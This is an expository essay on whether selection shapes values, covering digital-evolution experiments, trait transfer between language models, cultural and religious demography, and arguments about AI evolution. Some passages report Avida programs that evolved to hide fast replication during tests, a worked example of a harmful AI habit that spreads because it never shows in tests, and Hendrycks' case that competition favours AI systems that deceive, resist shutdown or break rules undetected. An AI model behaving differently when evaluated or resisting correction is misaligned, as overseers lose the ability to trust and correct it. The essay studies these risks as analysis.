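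Parasites usually appeared in Tierra within a few million instructions. In one case, an error in a single bit made a program measure its length as 45 instructions instead of 80. It copied only the first 45, so its offspring lacked the routine for copying. Tierra let programs run one another's code but not overwrite it, so the offspring could still multiply by using a neighbour's routine.

Further adaptations followed, none of which Ray had designed into the first program. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions got around this resistance. "Hyper-parasites" then evolved. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, it lost control of its own processor, which from then on made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. Some of these evolved into programs of 61 instructions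 that could reproduce only beside others like themselves. Finally, cheats of 27 instructions evolved that sat between these cooperating neighbours and diverted their processors.

These results bear on Carlsmith's suggestion that a hypercompetitive world might at least be varied. Ray started one population with 20 sizes of program and turned mutation off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he added a parasite and ran the experiment again, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after 35 million instructions. The parasites did best when their hosts were common, which kept any one host from taking over. But the programs varied only in how they made copies, because there was nothing else to do in Tierra.

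Tierra is sometimes described as a second case of replicators evolving to be smaller. *Messenger*, a University of Delaware publication, reports that the smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray gives the improvement as a factor of 5.75, reached within a few hours. Some of that speed came from doing more work on each pass through a loop, a technique human programmers also use.

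But whether programs shrank and became simpler or grew more elaborate depended on a single number that Ray chose, which set how a program's share of processor time varied with its length. When every program got the same amount of time, small programs had the advantage because they had less to copy. When he gave large programs more than their proportional share, programs grew, in one run to over 23,000 instructions. When he gave time in exact proportion to length, programs stayed near 80 instructions long while the system executed between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then abruptly moved to lengths between 400 and 800.

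Two populations died out after their programs grew about ten times as long while the mutation rate stayed the same. Ray thinks they died out because hardly any program that long could still copy itself accurately. This resembles crossing the error threshold, except that no sturdier type was left to take over.

### Paying programs to do something else

Avida is a later system in which programs also copy themselves, but researchers can reward them for other activities. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) gave extra processing power to programs that carried out any of nine logical operations on numbers. The easiest operations doubled a program's processing power, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU finds the positions at which two 32-bit strings agree. The first program had 50 instructions and could perform none of the nine operations.

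| What earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine operations | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and most of the simpler operations | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two simpler operations Lenski and colleagues left out, so no particular one was necessary. But it never evolved when they rewarded no simpler operations. Some complex kind of mind might therefore never evolve by blind variation, even in a future environment that rewarded it very highly, if the steps towards it brought no benefit. Designers who can see the goal would not face this obstacle.

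In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that completed EQU would have lowered the program's fitness if EQU had not been rewarded, mostly because it disrupted other operations. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, EQU relied on 35 instructions, and losing any one of them would have destroyed it. EQU lasted because programs that kept it outcompeted those that lost it. Gómez-Emilsson hopes for an environment that rewards altruism in the same way. In Avida, however, the reward came from outside the population, and no program could take over its source.

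Chance affected the result too. In the closely studied population, the mutation just before EQU cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever had it. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU stopped working. Avida also gave programs processing power in proportion to their length, so length wasn't the disadvantage it had been for RNA in Spiegelman's tubes.

Competition can sometimes replace rewards that a researcher sets by hand. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes Avida runs with parasites that infected a host by performing one of the operations it used to gather resources. An infected host lost part of its processing power. Hosts could escape by using an operation that the parasites couldn't perform, and they evolved more complex operations with parasites than without them.

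### Programs that stopped copying during a test

An Avida experiment also showed that selection can defeat a safeguard. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried to stop programs from evolving faster replication so that he could study other effects of mutation. He placed each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while, then began to rise again.

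Ofria found that his test always supplied the same input numbers. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers and to copy quickly at other times. He switched to random inputs like those in the main environment, but replication rates kept rising. Some programs now sometimes performed the operations that sped up their replication and sometimes didn't. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then multiply faster. Ofria solved the problem by measuring replication in the main environment and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors.

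None of these programs needed to represent Ofria or the purpose of the test. He deleted programs that ran fast in the test, so the only fast programs left were those that happened to run slowly there. Ofria's test was objective, as Harris recommends for AI systems, but it failed because it measured programs under different conditions from those in which they reproduced.

The case shows that this can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, and people were unlikely to submit stories about tests that worked.

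### Do sturdy replicators beat fast ones?

Avida was also used for the first experimental test of "survival of the flattest", the prediction that replicators that tolerate copying errors can outcompete faster ones. Wilke and colleagues (2001) evolved two populations from each of 40 different programs, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the leading program from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as the leading program from the high-mutation population. The researchers then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, and the slower one won in every pair once the rate was high enough.

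Harris cites a virus experiment by Sanjuán and colleagues (2007) that confirmed the prediction. They used two populations of an RNA virus that infects livestock, one that replicated faster and one that tolerated mutations better. The faster population won under ordinary conditions, and the more tolerant one won when the researchers added chemicals that cause mutations.

Both experiments support the mathematics, but the researchers in both cases raised the mutation rate until the result reversed. To apply this to values, somebody would have to measure how often a value changes as people pass it on and how much those changes affect its spread.

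### Replicators from random code

Spiegelman started with a virus, and Ray and Lenski started with programs that could already copy themselves. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and the rest did nothing. The computer repeatedly joined two randomly chosen strings, ran them as one program that could rewrite its own code, and separated them again. The experimenters gave the programs no goal or reward.

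At first the strings changed without any clear pattern. But in about 40% of runs, a string that copied itself over its partner appeared and spread through the population within 16,000 rounds. This could happen even without random mutation, because the strings created variation by rewriting one another.

Bourrat's models had already suggested that replicators might eventually appear in a population of survivors. *Computational Life* extends the point to a population that begins with nothing that would count as a survivor. But the strings in its experiments had no way to protect themselves, since joining two of them let each overwrite the other. A society of long-lived minds could deny its members that power. The result also depended on the programming language. In one very simple language, a self-copying program was possible but never appeared.

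### How one language model passes traits to another

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are much closer to minds than any of these replicators. They also inherit features in a stranger way. Developers often train one model on text written by another, and the new model can pick up features that have nothing to do with what the text is about.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write only lists of numbers. They removed anything that didn't fit the required format, then trained a fresh copy of the same original model, the "student", on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training.

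Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure computer code, and they deleted numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while students of ordinary teachers almost never did.

The effect generally did not appear when teacher and student came from different original models. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If a student starts with the same parameters as its teacher did, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs, on any topic, cannot move it away from the teacher and will generally move it closer. The number lists apparently carried traces that affect only closely related models. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) later found that the transfer is fragile and that rewording the prompts usually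 suppressed it.

This result matters for natural selection because related models can inherit traits that nobody chose and that no reader could find in the training data. If developers kept a model because it was good at mathematics and used its output to train the next one, the new model could inherit an unrelated preference along with the skill. Geneticists call this hitchhiking, and Lenski and colleagues suspected that many slightly harmful mutations in Avida spread this way. However, the experiments on subliminal learning demonstrate only the inheritance, since the student models did not compete and the researchers picked the traits.

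### Strategies handed down among AI agents

Models can also pass on ideas in plain language, and the ideas may change along the way. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), each model in a chain received the previous model's text and wrote its own version. The texts tended to drift towards typical levels of qualities such as positivity and toxicity. Looser instructions, such as asking a model to continue a text instead of rephrasing it, made this drift stronger. No version had more successors than any other, so the change belonged entirely to the transmission term of the Price equation.

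Vallinder and Hughes (2024) added selection in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Their agents, each run by a language model, played a game in which one agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice the amount. Donors could see how the recipient had treated others. After each generation, the richer half of the agents survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

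Whether generosity benefited the agents depended on the model they ran on. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with far more resources on average than those on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those on GPT-4o. When the researchers let agents spend resources to reduce another's as a punishment, the Claude agents gained even more, while the others did not benefit. Populations running on the same model also had different outcomes, depending on how they happened to start.

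All the agents in a population ran on one model, so selection acted only on the written strategies, not on the model. But the model still affected every new strategy, because it interpreted the survivors' advice and wrote the next version. The differences between the three companies' models therefore reflect what developers had already trained into them more than what competition favours. All three models date from 2024 and are far behind today's.

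Later experiments put different dispositions in competition. For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which successful players became more numerous in the next round. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against classic strategies such as tit for tat, which copies its opponent's last move. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models stayed cooperative, which proved catastrophic in hostile settings. Anthropic's models were the most likely to resume cooperation after a betrayal.

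The researchers also varied the chance that a match would end after each move. A player has less reason to cooperate when the match may end before cooperation brings any benefit. A trusting disposition that failed in short matches could compete in longer ones, so the tournaments produced no single ranking of the models' characters.

Willis and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate?*, asked models to write complete strategies for the same game with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, then simulated competition among them. Whether aggression or cooperation did better depended on which model had written the strategies, so aggression has no fixed fitness if some models can turn it into more effective strategies than others can.

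### Could any of these replicators plan ahead?

In all these experiments, replicators tended to lose whatever didn't help them multiply, but the researchers had largely decided what would help. They made genes useless by supplying the enzyme, and made 35 interdependent instructions worth keeping by rewarding logic. The results therefore can't settle what a future economy of software minds would reward, or whether that would include kindness.

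They also leave out the agents that Christiano's reply to Hanson depends on, which accept a loss now for the sake of their successors. Selection by itself is poor at producing this behavior. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* reports Avida experiments in which programs inherited mutation rates that could evolve. The rates settled far below the level that would have produced the most improvement in the long run. Most mutations do harm immediately, and the rare useful ones may take many generations to pay off, so programs that copied themselves more accurately took over in the meantime. Mutation rates evolved to nearly the best level only in a simplified environment where populations could improve without first getting worse.

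A mind that cared about its distant descendants could choose the higher rate and accept the early losses. Avida's programs can't make that choice, though their populations run for many thousands of generations. Language models can reason about the future, but Vallinder and Hughes told their agents only to finish the game with as much as possible, and followed them for ten generations. Over that time, if one strategy left 5% more successors per generation than its rival, the ratio between their numbers would grow by a factor of only 1.6. With the 0.1% advantage in the earlier example of compounding growth, the ratio would grow by only 1%, which an experiment of that size couldn't distinguish from luck.

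## Which values have spread in human history

People can plan for their descendants, and their ways of life have competed for thousands of generations. Human history therefore provides a test that ten rounds of AI agents could not. The evidence is messier, though, because a value can spread through births, conquest, conversion or people changing their minds.

### The spread of farming

The rise of farming is the best historical case for selection. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi treats it as a change that competition produced and that most people at the time would probably not have chosen. Farming gets more food from an area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations fought over land, farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer.

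The advantage could have been small. If farmers' numbers grew just 0.1% a year faster than foragers', the ratio of farmers to foragers would have risen about 150-fold in 5,000 years.

Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. Individual families presumably chose to plant a field in a hungry year, but they didn't choose the world that resulted.

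Skeletons from many regions have more tooth decay and signs of poor nutrition after farming arrived. This evidence of worse health can mislead, however, because an illness usually marks the bones only if the patient survives it for some time. More marks could mean that more people were living through illnesses that had once killed quickly.

Assadi cites a 1991 study of European genes by Robert Sokal and colleagues for the claim that farmers displaced foragers, and calls his own reading of it "plausible". Ancient DNA has since strengthened the claim for Europe, where the first farmers descended mostly from people who had come from Anatolia, in present-day Turkey. But in the Near East, where farming began earlier, the first farmers descended largely from local foragers. So farming spread partly because farmers replaced foragers and partly because foragers took up farming. Genetic evidence can't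 show whether the newcomers to Europe prevailed by fighting, having more children or bringing diseases.

Farming is a practice, so foragers who took it up could in principle have kept their old values. They were copying a rival's strategy, as Christiano recommends. No one knows how far they kept those values, because they left no written record of them.

### Groups that forbid children and groups that want many

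The Shakers, a Protestant sect that began in England in 1747, require celibacy. A group of them reached America in 1774, and over the next century the movement built 19 settlements in ten states. The Los Angeles Times (1994) puts its membership in the 1850s at 6,000, though other estimates are lower. In *Sabbathday Lake Shaker Village*, Bouchard attributes the later decline largely to celibacy. In 2025 a new recruit brought the number of Shakers in the world to three.

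The Shakers grew for decades despite a rule against having children. They gained converts, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that they raised orphans and took in "Winter Shakers", who worked in exchange for shelter during the cold months. All of these people were born to outsiders, so the Shakers depended on their neighbours having children, much as the parasites in the RNA experiments depended on their hosts.

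The Amish, who live in farming communities and limit their use of modern technology, have grown almost entirely through their own children, since hardly anyone joins from outside. According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), about 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as adults. If a couple has five children and 85% stay, that makes 4.25 new members for every two parents, so the population roughly doubles each generation.

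According to Elizabethtown College, the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. At that rate, it would reach eight billion in about 285 years. The latest annual increase was only 2.5%, which would double the population in 28 years and delay that point by more than a century. Both projections assume that Amish families stay large and keep their children in the church as the Amish grow from a tiny minority to most of humanity.

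Related groups give reason to doubt this. Bostrom's example of ideas that raise fertility is the Hutterites, another Anabaptist sect, with an average of nine births per woman. That figure comes from a 1953 study, and Hutterite families have become much smaller since.

### Will large families take over?

Fertility can also run in families through genes. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) changed one assumption in the United Nations' population model by letting people partly inherit their parents' fertility. In the UN's version, once a country has moved from large families to small ones, its birth rate fluctuates around a fixed long-term average.

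Suppose half of women have one child and half have three. The average woman has two children, but three quarters of all children grow up in the larger families, so the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children. If genes account for 30% of the variation in family size (a heritability of 0.3), the next generation's average rises by 0.3 × 0.5, to 2.15.

Collins and Page chose 0.3 as the midpoint of estimates from studies of twins and families. They also assumed that family sizes vary as random counts would. Under that assumption, the average child always comes from a family with one more child than the average woman has, so in countries that already have small families, the birth rate rises by 0.3 children per generation, and nothing in the model stops the increase.

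| Forecast for the end of the century | UN method | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman, world | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Children per woman, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| Children per woman, North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

Among Danish twins, the heritability of fertility was close to zero before families began to shrink, then rose as high as 0.4 to 0.5. Once people could limit their families, inherited differences in how much they wanted children may have begun to affect how many they had. This could explain why genes still influence fertility, even though selection should have eliminated the less fertile variants long ago.

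Collins and Page also cite a Danish sample in which the 8.8% of people with four or more siblings had 15.1% of the group's children. But the count stopped when people in the sample were about 26, so the difference may partly reflect people from large families having children earlier.

Arenberg and colleagues (2022) argue in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that a population will not necessarily grow, even though people from large families tend to have large families. They used surveys of 48 mostly developing countries, which have about 60% of the world's births, to compare how many children women born at different times between 1950 and 1989 had had by age 30. The number fell in 46 of the countries. In India, it fell in all 16 groups they examined, defined by region, religion, education and whether the women lived in towns. The most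 fertile type of family may therefore come to dominate the population and still have too few children to replace itself.

Their second argument is that a group can have many children and still shrink because too many of them leave it. In their model, women belong to a high-fertility or a low-fertility type, and daughters usually take after their mothers. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average, and 80% of those daughters stay in the high-fertility type, so each mother has an average of only 0.96 high-fertility daughters. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters on average, and a quarter of those daughters switch to the high-fertility type, which is too few to make up the difference.

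With these numbers, selection favours large families, and high-fertility women come to make up about three quarters of the population. The population still shrinks by about 1.3% per generation, but it would grow if 82% of high-fertility women's daughters took after them instead of 80%.

The dispute is about quantities. Collins and Page assume that no new way of life will make families smaller, though they concede that one might. Arenberg and colleagues calculate that Collins and Page's model also implies that birth rates in rich countries should have risen over the past half century, but they mostly fell. The Amish easily pass Arenberg and colleagues' test. Amish women have an average of 2.5 daughters, 85% of whom stay Amish, so each woman has about 2.1 Amish daughters.

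Hanson discusses both papers in *How Long Will Population Fall?* and finds it suspicious that selection would reverse the fall in birth rates now, when it did not do so during the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome. One of the 2019 paper's two authors replied in a comment that anyone who expects a lasting decline must explain how culture can keep offsetting an accumulating genetic effect. New distractions from parenthood would offset it if they kept appearing, but nobody knows whether they will.

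### When believers' children leave

Religion is the best-documented case of a value whose holders have more children but which many people raised with it abandon. Worldwide, Christian women had an average of 2.7 children in 2010–15, and women with no religion had 1.7, according to Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020*. Yet the Christian share of the world's population fell by 1.8 percentage points between 2010 and 2020. For every 100 adults under 55 who were raised as Christians, 17.1 had left Christianity and 5.5 other people had joined it. For every 100 who were raised without a religion, 7.5 had adopted one and 24.2 other people had given theirs up.

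These figures leave out people whose Christian parents did not raise them as Christians, so Christianity may be losing more people than the figures show. Pew Research Center notes that few countries collect data on this.

In the United States, the demographer Lyman Stone calculated how many children each religious group would need to offset its losses. The Institute for Family Studies' *America’s Growing Religious-Secular Fertility Divide* sets out his results, which combine birth rates from 2019 with rates of joining and leaving from 2014 and ignore immigration:

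| Group | Children needed per woman | Estimated actual number | Change in one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic and Orthodox | 3.1 | 1.9 | About −40% |
| Liberal Protestant denominations | 3.0 | 1.5–1.6 | −48% |
| Conservative Protestant denominations | 2.4 | 1.8 | −26% |
| Pentecostal | 1.8 | 2.1 | Growth |
| Conservative churches outside any denomination | 0.8 | 1.9 | More than doubles |
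| No religion | 0.8–0.9 | 1.3 | +50–60% |

Catholics and members of the conservative independent churches have the same number of children, but under Stone's method the Catholic population would shrink by two fifths while the independent churches would more than double. The difference comes entirely from people joining or leaving each group. The method assumes that current rates will hold, which Stone says is certainly wrong, partly because a group that grows large has fewer outsiders left to recruit.

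Newer data show the same pattern. *Religion, fertility and child-rearing* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) found that American Christians aged 40 to 59 had had 2.2 children on average, compared with 1.8 for people with no religion. *Religious switching* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the same survey, reports that six people had left Christianity for each one who had joined. Among Catholics the ratio was 8.4 to one, and 43% of those raised in the faith had left it. Bostrom cites a study that found a 20% advantage in reproductive fitness among Catholic women, which is far too little to offset these losses.

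Christianity and irreligion are about equally good at keeping their children in America. About 73% of Americans raised as Christians are still Christian, and 73% of those raised without a religion still have none. The ratio of six to one arises mainly because over six times as many children were raised Christian as were raised without a religion. If everyone who left one group joined the other, and these rates and family sizes never changed, the two would settle at about 54% Christian and 46% not. With equal family sizes they would settle at half each, so the Christian advantage of more than a fifth in births would add only four percentage points to their share.

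When people leave a church, its advantage in births can also shrink. Schubert, Skirbekk and Nisén (2026) used Finnish registers from 1995 to 2019 to follow couples' church membership and childbearing. They conclude that secularisation can lower fertility in a self-reinforcing way, as falling membership changes the shares of couples in which both partners, one partner or neither belongs to the church.

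How often people leave their childhood religion depends on where they live. Pew Research Center's *Globally, 1 in 10 adults under 55 have left their childhood religion* (2025) finds that 99% of people raised as Muslims or Hindus keep their religion, but in the United States only 77% of those raised Muslim and 82% of those raised Hindu do. In the most developed countries, a median of 18% of adults under 55 have switched religion, compared with 3% in the least developed. Law also plays a part. Algeria, Brunei, Egypt and Malaysia all penalise people who leave Islam for another religion, so a government can use force to make a value pass more reliably from parents to children.

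A religion's success at recruiting also varies by country. Deseret News (2026) reports that in Brazil 15% have joined Protestantism as adults and 6% have left it, while in the United States 8% have joined and 14% have left.

### An unusual period

People who cared only about leaving descendants would not behave as most people do today. Men would donate as much sperm as they could to sperm banks, and women would donate eggs. Bostrom says human nature is in an "evolutionary disequilibrium" because people's dispositions evolved in conditions that no longer exist. If technology and society stayed as they are, he would expect people to evolve either the direct desire for descendants that Hanson predicts or a strong dislike of birth control. A culture that forbade birth control might take over first, since culture can change faster than genes.

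In a 2009 blog post, Hanson called the present the "dream time" because people are now rich enough to act on beliefs and ideals that do nothing for their survival or reproduction. He expects this to be temporary, and Assadi gives the economic reason. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only limited wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and a rising population could then push incomes back to subsistence, as in Bostrom's scenario of uploads that copy themselves.

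Assadi adds that technology now changes so quickly that an institution suited to one level of technology has no time to displace its rivals before the next level arrives. That may be why practices that look like handicaps can persist. His example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. If technology ever stopped advancing, the institutions best suited to that level would have time to displace their rivals.

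Hanson's later *Our Big Oops* compares culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver corrects the steering quickly enough. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly. War, famine and disease destroyed those that went wrong, and neighbouring cultures replaced them. Since then, he argues, most of these cultures have merged into one shared by the world's elites, and cultures rarely die because peace and wealth protect them. Meanwhile, activists change norms for reasons unrelated to survival. In the Price equation, these changes correspond to a smaller selection term and a larger transmission term.

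He calls the result cultural drift. He expects it in norms that people can't easily abandon alone, and sees falling fertility as the clearest sign. It doesn't affect technology or business methods, which individuals and firms can vary on their own. He thinks that if the Amish or the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) replaced everyone else, they would build their own rich and peaceful monoculture and start to drift too.

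Fertility is Hanson's strongest example because it directly affects who leaves descendants. He also lists rising drug addiction, excessive regulation and too much spending on medicine, but he doesn't show that any of these makes a culture less likely to survive. Rich and poor countries also differ in how often people change religion, which suggests that the monoculture is far from complete.

His claim about the speed of change is better supported. The Week's *US Christianity's long decline has halted, Pew finds* reports that the Christian share of American adults fell from 78% in 2007 to 62% in 2023–24. Births can't explain this, since Christians were having more children than other Americans. Even if the two groups had swapped family sizes, a whole generation of births would have lowered the share only to about 74%. Pew Research Center's *How religion declines around the world* (2025) reports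 that the religious share of the population fell by at least five percentage points in 35 countries between 2010 and 2020.

Heredity can change just as fast. In 2014, 53% of Americans raised without a religion still had none as adults, and by 2023–24 the figure had reached 73%, according to Smith and colleagues. A forecast that holds such rates constant for even one generation is doubtful. Rapid change can also stop. The decline of American Christianity levelled off around 2020, and in the 2026 survey behind Pew Research Center's *Religious affiliation*, 28% of adults had no religion, about the same as three years earlier. Religious labels are also only a rough guide to people's values, since someone can leave a church and keep most of its ethics.

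### Do people copy ideas or rebuild them?

All of these calculations treat a value as something a person either adopts from someone else or doesn't. The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks this is usually the wrong picture. In *An Objection to the Memetic Approach to Culture* (2000), he considers a chain of people who each reproduce the previous person's drawing. A meaningless squiggle changes along the chain, but a five-pointed star stays the same because everyone recognises it and draws the star they already know.

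The star meets Godfrey-Smith's test for a replicator, since each drawing resembles the last and exists because of it. It fails Sperber's test, which also requires that the information that makes the two drawings alike come from the earlier one, because the people who drew the star already had most of that information in their heads.

Sperber and others explain much of culture by "attraction". People reconstruct what they see and hear and tend to make similar errors, so ideas converge on forms that are easy to remember, understand or produce. An idea can become common this way even if no version of it has more successors than another. The texts that language models passed along a chain similarly drifted without selection.

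The psychologist Susan Blackmore is the best-known defender of memes as replicators. In *The Meme Machine* (1999), she distinguishes copying a product from copying the instructions for making it. A cook who copies a soup by tasting it has to guess how it was made, and every wrong guess passes to the next cook. If the cooks hand on a written recipe, a mistake in making one pot is not copied into the next. Sperber replies that people have to work out what instructions mean, so they still supply part of the content.

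Blackmore (2014), in *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness*, concedes that most human memes are still "naked replicators", with nothing like a body to carry them. She thinks culture is moving towards a better system, in which presses and factories make books, cars and phones that compete for buyers. This supports her case for technologies and texts more than for values, because there are no instructions for producing a value such as loyalty, and a child has to infer it from what loyal people do.

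Most researchers who build mathematical models of culture take a different view. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd argued in 2002 that cultural evolution doesn't need replicators. Even if attraction pulls ideas towards a few stable forms, selection can still determine which of them becomes most common. A society can also preserve an idea accurately even when individuals copy it badly. Suppose a learner misreads any one person's view a fifth of the time. If she observes nine people who agree and adopts whatever most of them seem to believe, she will be wrong only about 2% of the time.

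That calculation holds only if her mistakes are independent. Sperber argues that they often aren't, because the same mind makes all nine guesses and is biased in the same direction each time. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether selection or attraction explains a value's spread. Attraction is at work if learners who start from different versions converge on one, while selection is at work if learners copy each version faithfully and some versions gain more adherents.

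This difference matters for the far future because attraction can protect a value that doesn't help its holders multiply, but only while minds keep the same leanings. If human children pick up a concern for fairness easily because of how their brains work, minds built differently might not pick it up at all, even without competition.

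## Do AI systems in use evolve by natural selection?

AI models already compete for users. Companies train many of them, people choose between them, and the companies build new models partly from those that did well. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection will act on this process and probably favour systems that work against human interests.

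Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems will vary, because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. One firm may tell its agent never to break the law, and another may tell its own not to get caught. Heredity, which he calls retention, requires only that new systems resemble older ones. This happens when developers modify existing models or reuse designs and training data. *Instrumental succession* (2026) compares training on human text to the inheritance of acquired characteristics, since models absorb habits of language that people learned during their lives.

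Systems will also differ in fitness, because developers copy and improve the ones people use, and abandon the rest. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Chrome won users from Internet Explorer, and Microsoft eventually built a new browser on the technology behind Chrome.

He then argues that the traits that spread would include usefulness, but also the mere appearance of usefulness, because people reward answers they believe to be true. A system that is hard to switch off would outlast one that isn't, even if it is hard only because its owner's business depends on it. An agent that can break a rule undetected has more options than one that never breaks rules. If a careful developer refused to build such agents, a less careful one could take its customers.

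Hendrycks calls these traits selfish, meaning that they help a system spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. Even a program that takes over a clerk's job can count as selfish. But the term is so broad that selection favours selfishness almost by definition, and it doesn't follow that the winners will deceive people or seize power. That depends on whether such behaviour succeeds in the market.

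He argues from history that competition has already led developers to give up some control. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Later chess programs taught themselves to play, and language models have gained abilities that their developers did not expect. Developers repeatedly gave up transparency for performance, which shows that they will accept less control, but it does not show that competition has produced systems with aims of their own.

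### The comparison with domestic animals

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders wanted obedient dogs and often killed aggressive ones or prevented them from breeding, so dogs became tamer. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly but draws a conclusion that follows only when selection is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which traits to favour.

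A population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are more domesticated than cats, because people decide which ones to train, release and withdraw. For example, OpenAI trained and released GPT-5, which did not arise through GPT-4 copying itself and competing in the wild.

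Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the result depends on what the people in control want.

They also argue that AI development is far from the paradigm cases in Godfrey-Smith's scheme, because engineers redesign systems in large steps and companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes their lines of descent. The point about borrowing is weaker than it looks, because bacteria also take genes from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that this lets them evolve antibiotic resistance without waiting for the right mutation. Borrowing makes it harder to say which lineage has won, but it can help a trait spread.

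A market might still produce AI systems that nobody wants, because each company has to keep up with its rivals. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition. Passengers wanted safe flights, regulators demanded them, and the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped bankrupt Pan Am by exposing its poor security. They concede that AI can go wrong in many more ways than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well. Customers may also find AI's failures harder to recognise than a plane crash, because a flattering answer may please the person it misleads.

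### What breeders cannot see

Breeders can select only for what they observe. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature acts on every internal organ. If people judge an AI system by its answers, they favour answers that look right. These answers will usually be right, but people will favour them even when they are wrong.

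An intelligent system might also work out what its developers were looking for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would need selfish aims before it had any reason to hide them, so deception can't explain how those aims arose. For natural selection to produce selfishness, it would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

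The programs that evolved to pass Charles Ofria's test in Avida show that this reply is incomplete. They had no aims to hide, but selection made them behave as if they were concealing their speed.

A made-up example shows how this could happen with AI models. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a harmful habit, and in a tenth of those models the habit never appears during tests. The developer rejects every model that shows the habit, and also rejects 5% of harmless models by mistake. The first round removes nine tenths of the harmful models. The rest behave perfectly during tests, so they always pass. If new models inherit these traits, the hidden habit spreads from one model in 10,000 to about one in 60 after 100 rounds.

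Without the mistaken rejections, the hidden habit would stay at one in 10,000. Developers can also change their tests between rounds, as Ofria did, which would break the pattern. Inheritance of this kind is plausible, since the experiments on subliminal learning found that models can pick up traits from data even when no reader could find those traits in it.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two ways in which AI could evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, an open environment determines which systems multiply, and human control weakens. They warn that selfish replication then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. In Ray's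 Tierra, for example, parasites evolved although nobody rewarded them.

Müller and colleagues think that breeding AI could erode the breeder's control. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait helps a cow or a maize plant escape. Developers breed AI systems for intelligence, the advantage that lets humans control other species. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the authors' own institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that imperfect attempts to control reproduction select most strongly for whatever evades them, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The evolving system need not be intelligent; the rabies virus, for example, has no intelligence but manipulates its hosts.

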